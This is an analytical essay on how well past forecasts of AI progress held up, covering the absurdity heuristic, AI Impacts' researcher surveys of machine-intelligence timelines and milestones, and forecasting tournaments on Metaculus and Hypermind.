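Calling claims absurd therefore does worse than saying "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of those claims come true. That threshold rises to about 27% if people use "absurd" to mean a probability of 10%, and falls to about 10% if they mean one in a thousand.

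Nobody seems to have collected a fair sample of claims that people called absurd and counted how many came true. The graded records of futurists are a rough substitute. The table shows the average log scores of three imaginary readers, each of whom gave every forecast on a list the same probability. The scores are based on the hit rates found by Luu and by the volunteers who graded Kurzweil.

| Share that came true | Reader who gave 1% | Reader who gave 10% | Reader who gave 50% |
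|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Kaku, graded by Luu) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 7% (Kurzweil, graded by Luu) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 10% (Dixon, graded by Luu) | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 15% (roughly break-even) | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 42% (Kurzweil, graded by volunteers) | 1.94 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

A reader who dismissed every forecast would have easily beaten one who said "I don't know" on Luu's grades, but would have done very badly on the volunteers' grades. Neither result settles whether absurdity is evidence, because these lists mix ordinary forecasts with absurd-sounding ones and nobody graded the absurd-sounding ones separately. Yudkowsky's claim might be true, but he gave no count to support it.

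A commenter objected in 2007 that the argument started from things that had looked absurd and then happened, which is a heavily selected sample. Another reader added that most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly. ABC News' *1900 Predictions of the 20th Century* has examples that support both sides. In June 1900 the American senator Albert Beveridge dismissed talk that the Russian government would fall as "wild, absurd, ill-informed", and it fell in 1917. But newspapers of the time also predicted that New York would have 30 million inhabitants, with commuters arriving from 500 miles away by submarine and personal airship. Other people expected an end to war, slang and materialistic Christmases. A journalist chose these predictions for their interest a century later, so they can't show what percentage of absurd-sounding predictions come true either.

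Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that one wrong dismissal can outweigh many correct ones. If one dismissed claim in ten comes true, giving every claim 1% earns an average penalty of 0.47 under logarithmic scoring, while giving every claim 10% earns 0.33. Compared with 10%, 1% gains 0.095 on each claim that fails and loses 2.30 on each claim that succeeds, so it takes about 24 correct dismissals to offset one mistake. Someone who dismisses claims as absurd may feel safe after being right 20 times in a row, yet a single mistake would still leave them with a worse overall score than if they had given every claim 10%.

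This defence is correct, but it supports a more modest conclusion than Yudkowsky's. It shows that 1% is too low if 10% of the claims come true, but in that example 50% is a much worse estimate. The original objector later separated two meanings of "absurd" that the argument had conflated: that a claim is implausible on its surface, and that its probability is below one in a hundred or a thousand. He thought surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but agreed that it could never by itself justify assigning such a low probability to a forecast of the distant future.

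"I don't know" also can't always mean 50%. If ten people name ten different years for the arrival of human-level AI, at most one of them is right, so nobody can coherently give each of them a 50% chance. Yudkowsky himself explained why in his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He called the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in the film *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition", meaning that it picks out one possibility from so many that it needs a great deal of evidence before it deserves any attention. By that reasoning, a detailed forecast should start far below 50%, whether or not it sounds absurd.

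### Where to stop arguing

Alexander took up the problem after mocking Neom, a Saudi building project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, by his description, as long as Ireland. His main argument was that the idea was absurd. A reader asked whether this was the bias he had warned others against, since he took AI risk seriously and many people find that absurd too.

He replied that every argument relies on a judgement of absurdity somewhere. If he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis can't build at a tenth of the usual cost. He could have checked that against their past projects, but only by assuming that they have no secret construction technology. At some point he would have had to dismiss a possibility as too silly to investigate, and no formal rule determines when.

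He suggested that someone arguing in public stop at the first step the audience accepts. Nobody in his audience thought Neom would work, so he could laugh at it and move on. By contrast, when he was young, a friend recommended a book of studies that claimed to prove extrasensory perception. The sceptics he then read ridiculed the idea without explaining what was wrong with the studies, which was useless to a reader who wanted to know. Forecasts of rapid AI progress are much more like the second case, because informed people disagree about them. Just calling them science fiction gives the other side no reason to change its mind.

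Alexander found private judgement harder, and he thought Yudkowsky's three situations didn't help much with it because they apply when somebody has already supplied facts that contradict the first impression. A person thinking alone has to decide whether to look for such facts. Alexander offered what he called parts of a "mediocre answer". People can let others they trust challenge them, and occasionally check a belief they feel sure of. They can also record predictions and see how often they are right. If the things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing claims too early. That rate is more than twice the 15% break-even point, so such a person would do better to say "I don't know".

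Alexander's last suggestion was to ask why a claim has come up. If someone wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, there is nothing to investigate. Neom deserved consideration because a government planned to spend $500 billion on it, so a sceptic had to explain why a government would do that for an absurd idea. Alexander's explanation was that the ruler was a megalomaniac and his advisers were afraid to object. He admitted that he hates this kind of argument, because it attacks people's motives instead of their claim. AI companies profit when investors believe that progress will be fast, so it is tempting to attack their motives too. Their interest is a reason to check their figures, but it can't show that the figures are wrong.

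### Beliefs that change on sight

If absurdity bias affects forecasts of AI, people should be surprised by AI systems they had good reason to expect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reported this kind of surprise in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had expected language models to improve fast and had no theory about why progress would stop, but some part of him was surprised when he first used one of the latest models.

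He gives several examples of what he calls his gut lagging behind his head. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured a smarter version that he could talk to. In 2022 he had agreed with a friend that intelligent agents would soon live in simulated worlds. A few months later, researchers put 25 artificial agents in a simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. Seeing this shifted his views, although nothing in the paper should have been news to him. He describes the experience as noticing that he had not been confused, but had failed to use information he already had.

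A rule of probability limits how often this should happen. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Call today's probability $p$ and the later one $p'$. Since no probability is negative,

$$p \ge \Pr(p' \ge xp)\times xp, \quad\text{so}\quad \Pr(p' \ge xp)\le \frac{1}{x}$$

So nobody should think their probability for something is more than 50% likely to ever double, or more than 10% likely to ever rise tenfold. Someone who gives a forecast a 1% chance of coming true, but suspects that next year's models will lead them to raise that to 20%, is being inconsistent and should raise the number now.

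Carlsmith's example of the mistake concerns the danger of AI rather than its rate of progress. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they saw that it was, and at 10% if they saw that it wasn't, so their overall estimate now should be 42%. But if they think about a frighteningly capable GPT-6 only in the abstract, they may guess 20% for that case, which lowers the overall estimate to 18%. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% probability to catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if such AI arrived, and he realised he would be far more frightened than that if it did. He more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe soon afterwards.

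Carlsmith's essay accepts that some predictable changes of mind are rational. If you are 80% sure that a river has a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being deadly, your risk of death is 8%. You should also expect that risk to rise to 10% when no sign appears that the river is safe. Feelings up close can be wrong too, since someone afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once aboard. Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to score points. Someone badgered into naming the odds that a potato will be the next president may say one in $10^{50}$ and then one in $10^{40}$, and this reveals nothing about their judgement. People who discover that an old estimate was far too low should say "oops" and change it, even if consistency would forbid so large a jump.

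Carlsmith's testimony is the best first-hand description of how strangeness affects a well-informed person, but it doesn't document an underestimate of progress. He explicitly expected the models to improve fast, and they did, though his feelings lagged behind. A sense of absurdity can make a dated forecast too low only if it influences the forecast itself. His clearest example of such influence is on his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and no outcome has yet shown whether that estimate was too low or too high.

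### Too vivid to doubt

Other writers think science fiction makes people too willing to believe forecasts. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* argues that a prediction spreads more easily if it makes a good story. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 today, so entertaining forecasts have an advantage over those that are only accurate.

Its main example compares the 2011 film *Contagion* with the pandemic that began in late 2019. The film's makers hired a scientist who had helped eradicate smallpox. In the film, the virus kills 25 to 30% of the people it infects, within 48 hours, and society nearly collapses. The essay puts the real death rate for people under 70 at between 0.005% and 1%, with death usually at least two weeks after exposure. It proposes being more sceptical of any prediction that could be the plot of a successful film, would make the times "interesting"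 and is due within three or four decades.

The comparison shows that film-makers exaggerate, but not that anyone's probability for a pandemic was too high. A viewer who dismissed the whole idea as a film plot would have been badly surprised in 2020. The essay also suggests that people want great things to happen in their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala's data on AI predictions didn't support the strongest version of that idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The test fits some AI forecasts much better than others. A robot uprising is a familiar film plot, but few people would want to watch a film about a program that finishes two days of software work half the time, even though programmers would find that prospect startling.

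Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence describes a subtler effect, in which people treat stories as precedents even when they don't believe them. More than half the time, he wrote, people answered his attempts to discuss advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Because such stories are easy to recall, they determine which questions people ask. People discuss whether humans would win a war against robots, and never consider the many other kinds of machine that someone could build. Film-makers also leave out probable events that would be dull to watch. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noted that no one makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be more likely than a victory over invading monsters.

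Fiction can make one vivid future seem likelier than it is, and it can make a sober forecast seem childish because it resembles a film. When someone first told Carlsmith about the dangers of AI, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he failed to imagine ordinary conversation with a computer, partly because he assumed that the real future could not look like anything in science fiction, and so he expected too little. These are one person's memories, and *Beware the science fiction bias* contains no measurements, so the size of either effect is unknown.

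### Is exponential progress inevitable?

People who think absurdity misleads forecasters often recommend trusting trends instead. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examine what that trust assumes. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists treat the change as certain, while weak ones call it probable. Weak skeptics think others have the growth rate or the curve wrong, while strong ones doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology over the long term.

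Fisher and Severini trace the idea back to 1904, when the American historian Henry Adams observed how quickly coal output was doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's version is more careful. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but argues that a new technology always takes over and that the whole sequence keeps growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini reply that the past pattern doesn't guarantee that another technology will take over. They cite economic research suggesting that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more effort than the last. They conclude that being certain of exponential progress is closer to faith in technology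 than to science.

Luu gives the example of Kurzweil's forecasts for computer hardware. Kurzweil drew a curve through past measurements and predicted that the growth rate itself would keep rising, without looking at what was producing the curve. Semiconductor engineers already knew that the recent burst of growth was temporary, and lecturers were telling undergraduates so. The doubters had the better abstract evidence, so their doubt was not absurdity bias, even if the forecast also sounded wild.

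Fisher and Severini also criticise the sceptics. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%. Modis had assumed a ceiling, just as Kurzweil had assumed there was none, although Modis had called his forecast notional.

Early data can't settle such a dispute. On a standard S-curve with ceiling $K$, a quantity $N$ grows at the rate $r(1-N/K)$, so when $N$ reaches a tenth of $K$, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. METR's estimates for recent models are far too uncertain to reveal so small a change. This is a serious objection to extrapolating the time horizon to 2035 and calling the result inevitable. It matters less for forecasts of the next year or two, because a ceiling would have to slow growth sharply and soon to change them much. In the 16 months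 after the preprint appeared, METR's series showed no such slowdown.

### How far strangeness should lower a probability

These criticisms don't refute Yudkowsky's account of how absurdity can override better evidence. His claim that relying on absurdity has done worse than ignorance remains unproven, and his view that absurdity should count for nothing is probably wrong, because strange futures usually require many things to change at once. If a scenario depends on ten independent developments, each 70% likely, its probability is under 3%. Someone who judges it far-fetched is then roughly right, even without doing the arithmetic.

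The same feeling of absurdity misleads when a strange future requires only a few developments. Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction in 1942. A world with atomic power was very different from Rutherford's but only a few discoveries away. If a future requires two independent developments, each with a 70% chance of happening, the probability of both is 49%.

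Even where strangeness is evidence against a forecast, it has to be very strong evidence to justify contempt. Suppose a forecast has a 20% chance of coming true, ignoring how it sounds. For its strangeness to lower that chance to 1%, strange-sounding forecasts would have to be about 25 times as common among those that fail as among those that come true. That is possible only if no more than 4% of the forecasts that come true sound strange. If strangeness is only twice as common among the failures, the probability should fall from 20% to 11%.

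*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, suggests that the size of the error also depends on whether the question is about feasibility or timing. The writer's impression, which was not based on a count, was that educated opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become technically feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but often expect things too soon. If that is right, people who doubt a strange forecast are usually wrong to say it will never happen, but often right that it won't happen by the predicted date. Surveys that ask researchers for dates can test the claim about timing.

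## Since 2016: Surveys of AI researchers against outcomes

Katja Grace, who found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts, also leads a series of surveys of AI researchers. Her project, AI Impacts, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In every round, it asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, and nobody can grade those forecasts until HLMI arrives. In the first three rounds, it also asked about the same 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and some of those forecasts can already be checked.

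### How the date for HLMI moved

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) sent the first round of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Most respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and a smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In defining HLMI for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

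| Survey date | Authors invited | Replies | 50% year, every task (HLMI) | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | two conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | same two conferences | about 740 (17%) | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 |
| October 2023 | six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | same six | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

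The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), because AI Impacts published that round only in September 2026. Respondents had answered 21 months earlier, when the best model in METR's series had a time horizon of about 40 minutes.

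The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and another five years by the end of 2024. A separate survey from late 2019 also found little change since 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, got replies from 524 of 2,652 conference authors (20%) and used 296 of them. These respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, compared with 2058 when the researchers recalculated the 2016 answers by the same method. They also resurveyed the 2016 respondents, and among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people that change could be chance, but it gives no sign that three years of progress had made HLMI seem closer.

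When researchers move a forecast date earlier, they concede that the old date now looks too late, but it could still turn out to be right. Only one part of the 2016 forecast for HLMI can be checked so far. The panel gave a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2025, and it didn't. Their forecast made that the likely outcome, so we can learn almost nothing about their judgement from it.

The respondents also may not represent the field. The reply rate has halved since 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, Grace defended the method as much stronger than usual and pointed to another large survey of AI researchers, which had a reply rate of 4%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that also covers newer panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about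 AI. But according to Portfolio, the 2024 team thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the two biases shift the survey's forecasts in opposite directions.

People who replied to the 2016 survey had, on average, published for fewer years and been cited less than people who didn't. This probably had little effect on the results, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. Where respondents had gone to university predicted this far better. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. If technical knowledge determined the answers, one would expect seniority and citations to predict them better than place of study.

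Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting. Unlike entrants in a forecasting tournament, the respondents never receive a score for their predictions.

### Grading the milestones

A milestone counted as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The table gives the 2016 medians from the original paper, converted to calendar years. The 2022 medians come from Scott Alexander's June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. Alexander graded the list with the help of three judges, and the years of achievement are his except where the table names someone else.

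| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Year achieved | Error of the 2016 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 | underestimate, 1 year |
| Write simple Python code, such as quicksort | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 | underestimate, 3 years |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a person | 2024 | 2027 | 2022 (disputed) | underestimate, 2 years |
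| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | underestimate, 4 years |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 | underestimate, 3 years |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2027 | 2020 (Zhang and colleagues); not by June 2023 (Alexander) | depends on the judge |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | not by June 2023 | overestimate, 4 years or more |
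| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | not by June 2023 | overestimate, 1 year or more |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2027 | not by June 2023 | not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after as few training games as they have played | 2034 | 2032 | not by June 2023 | not yet due |

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, two months before the survey opened, after playing perhaps a hundred million games against itself. The survey's Go question was whether a program could do it after only about 50,000 games, a rough estimate of how many Lee had played in his life. The answers therefore don't show that experts thought an AI victory at Go was decades away.

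All the judges agreed that the poker milestone had been met. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at Texas hold 'em, including a former World Series of Poker champion. Other verdicts are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, but Alexander lists it as unmet three years later. He also dates speech transcription to 2022 when grading the 2016 panel but marks it unmet when grading the 2022 panel. Zhang and colleagues count two of the 2016 milestones as met by January 2022, while Alexander's dates imply four, and only poker is on both lists.

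The Angry Birds failure may not count as one under the survey's definition, because respondents were forecasting when a lab could build a successful program. Nothing suggests that a leading lab ever put serious effort into the game, so the lack of a passing program doesn't show that labs couldn't build one.

Alexander concluded that the 2016 panel had got things "just right", with six errors in each direction. His most striking example was the school essay, which he says the panel expected AI to be able to write in 2023, the year it did. But the paper's own median is 2026, and by that figure the panel underestimated progress on essays by three years. Alexander seems to have used the raw answers of people whom the survey had asked for a date. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and combined them with those of people who had given probabilities for set years.

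Another weakness of his tally is that underestimates show up before overestimates. A milestone that arrives early counts as an underestimate at once, but one that is running late counts as an overestimate only after its forecast date has passed. A fairer comparison uses only forecasts that had already fallen due. By the medians in Alexander's table, nine milestones were due before 2023. Poker arrived on time, three others came up to a year late, and the judges hadn't passed the remaining five by June 2023. His six clear underestimates were all forecast for 2026, but so were nine other milestones that the judges hadn't passed.

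So the 2016 forecasts that had come due mostly overestimated progress. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with a better method, using each milestone's whole probability curve to calculate how many milestones the 2016 panel expected to be reached by January 2022. The expected number was 3.92, with a 95% range of one to seven, and by their strict count two had been reached. The overestimate is small and well within what chance could produce.

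The direction of the errors seems to depend on the kind of task. Most of the milestones that arrived earlier than forecast involved language or code, while laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds took longer than forecast. The absurdity heuristic could explain this if a machine that writes history essays sounded stranger in 2016 than one that folds shirts, and researchers discounted it more as a result. Blind ratings of how strange the 32 milestones sound would help to test that. But the large advances after 2016 also came in language models, and forecasters who ignored strangeness could have failed to predict that too.

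### Why the 2022 panel did worse

In the summer of 2022 Grace repeated the survey with mostly new respondents. Alexander counted nine milestones as achieved by the time he wrote, and all nine came earlier than this panel's median forecasts. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. Pluribus had won at poker in 2019, yet the median forecast for poker was 2027. The judges decided that AI could write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar images into classes by 2021, but the panel expected both in 2025. Grace had kept these items so that the two surveys would match.

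OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the panel had put between four and ten years away. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task and decided they must have misunderstood it, but that can't explain their forecasts for these five milestones.

Alexander suggests that many respondents picked a number of years away rather than a particular date. He draws on the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of human-level AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. A researcher who says "about six years" whenever a problem seems hard but solvable would answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the milestone were reached in 2023, the first answer would be off by one year and the second by five, though the same habit produced both.

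Comparing the two surveys gives a rough check on whether respondents had a fixed date in mind or always named the same number of years ahead. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone became three years later, halfway between the zero years a fixed date would produce and the six a fixed distance would. The date for winning at poker became eight years later, and the date for folding laundry five and a half. A few dates became earlier, including the one for proving publishable mathematical theorems, by 29 years.

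Platt's observation doesn't fit the HLMI forecasts, though. The forecast date barely changed for six years, so the distance to it shrank from 45 years to 38. Then, between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the average forecast for the 32 milestones moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers worked out their HLMI date from the tasks they expected machines to master, the two should have moved together. Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between people's HLMI and milestone forecasts in 2019.

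A simpler explanation for the 2022 results is that the respondents hadn't thought much about the questions. The first survey was designed to take 12 minutes, and only 39% of its respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive. A computer vision specialist has no particular reason to know what happened in poker. The 2019 respondents showed the same weakness when they gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being met by 2024. About five months after that survey, DeepMind published the program that Zhang and colleagues accept as having met it.

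The 2022 panel matters for the argument from strangeness because it is the best case in these surveys of experts underestimating AI. A researcher who expected a computer to master poker in 2027, eight years after one did, was probably unaware of what AI could already do rather than put off by a strange future. Absurdity could still partly explain the forecasts for the five ChatGPT milestones, since a program that answers open-ended questions well may have sounded far-fetched in 2022. But we can't tell from the surveys whether researchers found the idea absurd or just hadn't been paying attention.

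### Asking for a year or for a probability

In each round, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, which in 2023 were usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A consistent person would give equivalent answers to both versions, so someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years should also put the 50% date 20 years ahead.

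Real respondents are far from consistent. In 2023 the people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The earlier surveys have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues report that the request for years shortened timelines by 57% in 2019. Their coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which actually works out at

$$1 - e^{-0.57} \approx 43\%$$

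That is still a large effect. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight, and the published year of 2047 lies between two quite different answers. Both versions describe HLMI in the same words, so how strange it sounds can't explain the 17-year difference between the answers. Perhaps people who see "50 years" on the form take it as a hint about the sensible range.

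The analysts' choices matter as well. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates two steps, and each requires judgement. The analyst first fits a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to the three points that respondent $i$ gave, where $F_i(t)$ is the probability that the event has happened within $t$ years. The analyst then combines the curves. AI Impacts averages them and looks for the time $t$ at which

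$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Each curve is a gamma distribution, defined by a shape and a scale. Zhang and colleagues instead draw a single curve from the median shape and the median scale, which may not match any respondent's. For HLMI in 2016, this makes little difference, giving 2058 instead of 2061. For the Atari milestone, the averaging method gives 2025 and the median method gives late 2033 from the same survey answers. Agent57 reached the milestone about five years before the first date and more than thirteen years before the second. Both methods also assume that the probability eventually reaches 100%, so a respondent who thinks HLMI may never happen can't fully express that.

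### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap in the surveys is between the two descriptions of full human-level performance. In every round, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task more than 50 years before every occupation was automated. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 56 in December 2024.

On a plain reading, the occupation question doesn't demand more than the HLMI question, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain this. A job is made up of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, or very nearly. The HLMI date should therefore be later than the occupation date, or about the same.

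Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may associate jobs, but not tasks, with physical work. Others may have estimated when employers will actually replace all workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

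The order of the questions is another candidate, because respondents considered several specific jobs before they reached the question about every occupation.

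## 2019 to 2025: Forecasting tournaments against outcomes

Forecasting tournaments avoid two weaknesses of the surveys. Their questions will have definite answers within a few years, and the organisers score the entrants, often with prize money at stake. Survey respondents faced no penalty for predicting a computer victory at poker years after it had happened, but a tournament entrant has a reason to look it up. Three tournaments between 2019 and 2022 included questions about AI, and enough of those questions have resolved to show in which direction the forecasts were wrong.

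### Metaculus and the mix of questions

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a crowd forecast. The 111 questions covered periods ranging from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared those outcomes with the crowd's forecasts at the time each question closed.

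Each forecast was a full probability distribution, so Prieto could measure how far along it the outcome fell. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the crowd gave to a result of $x$ or lower, with every quantity arranged so that higher means faster progress. If the actual result is $x^*$, its percentile is

$$u = F(x^*)$$

When $u$ is 0.9, the crowd thought there was a 10% chance of faster progress than actually happened. Over many questions, the values of $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the crowd is unbiased, and bunch up near 1 if it keeps underestimating progress.

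Over all the resolved questions, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread. The picture changed when he separated the questions by subject.

| Subject | Example | Direction of the crowd's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | best result by a set date | underestimated progress |
| Computing hardware | computing power per dollar of the best graphics chip | overestimated progress |
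| Research output | number of new preprints in one part of machine learning | overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators | market value of certain technology companies | slight overestimate, within what chance could produce |

The errors had cancelled out, so whether this crowd seemed biased depended on how many questions of each kind the organisers happened to include. With twice as many benchmark questions, the same people might have appeared to underestimate AI.

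Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress. One hardware question used the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of preprints in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Even without those questions, forecasters still underestimated benchmark scores. However, most of the forecasts were for dates before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about the years since.

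It's hard to see how a sense of absurdity could have caused these underestimates. Some of the benchmarks measured perplexity, which is roughly how badly a language model predicts the next word. A forecast that the best perplexity will fall from, say, 20 to 15 sounds dull, whatever it may imply about later machines.

The crowd also wasn't very accurate. Metaculus uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range gets zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts did no better than an even spread. When the crowd's forecasts were too high, they were also too confident. If they had been well calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th, but more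 fell below the 10th.

Two other sets of Metaculus questions don't support the idea that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. A mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts answered the first set in late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no bias in their forecasts on the 34 questions that had resolved, though there were too few to split by subject. He also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had overestimated progress.

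### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether a program could recognise actions in short videos and whether it could classify small images altered to fool it.

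| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in June 2025, but Google's model Minerva came within two points of that three years early. They overestimated progress only on resistance to deliberate tampering, which is closer to a safety property than to raw ability.

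The MATH miss is weaker evidence of underestimation than it appears, because Google published Minerva's result on the day the question resolved. If the result had come out a day later, the record on the resolution date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as an overestimate, even though the forecasters would still have badly misjudged the near future.

In 2021 Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters in this contest expected MATH scores above 50% by 2025, since the best system at the time scored 6.9%. He noticed that their trend was consistent with 80% by 2028 and wrote, "This still just seems wild to me". He had helped to create the test, and at least one person had told his group that it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code scored 84.3%, though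 readers disputed whether that counted, since the contests the problems came from do not allow calculators.

Steinhardt, who knew the field, found a forecast of AI progress far-fetched, and progress then exceeded it. But he trusted the forecasters over his own impression and expected faster progress from then on. The forecasters evidently found their forecast believable, and it was still 38 points too low for 2022. Steinhardt's surprise is good evidence that such forecasts feel strange, but it doesn't explain why the forecasters guessed too low.

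The forecasters may simply not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, so the 60 to 70 participants earned about $20 per question on average. Hypermind's software also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without this limit, but that removing it would probably have made no difference for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limits. They gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% in 2026.

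A reader suggested a better starting point, which was how fast scores rise after researchers publish a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is only one example, too few for a base rate, but it shows that a jump of MATH's size had happened before. A forecaster who had collected such cases would have assigned a higher probability to a high score, even with no opinion on whether machines could do mathematics.

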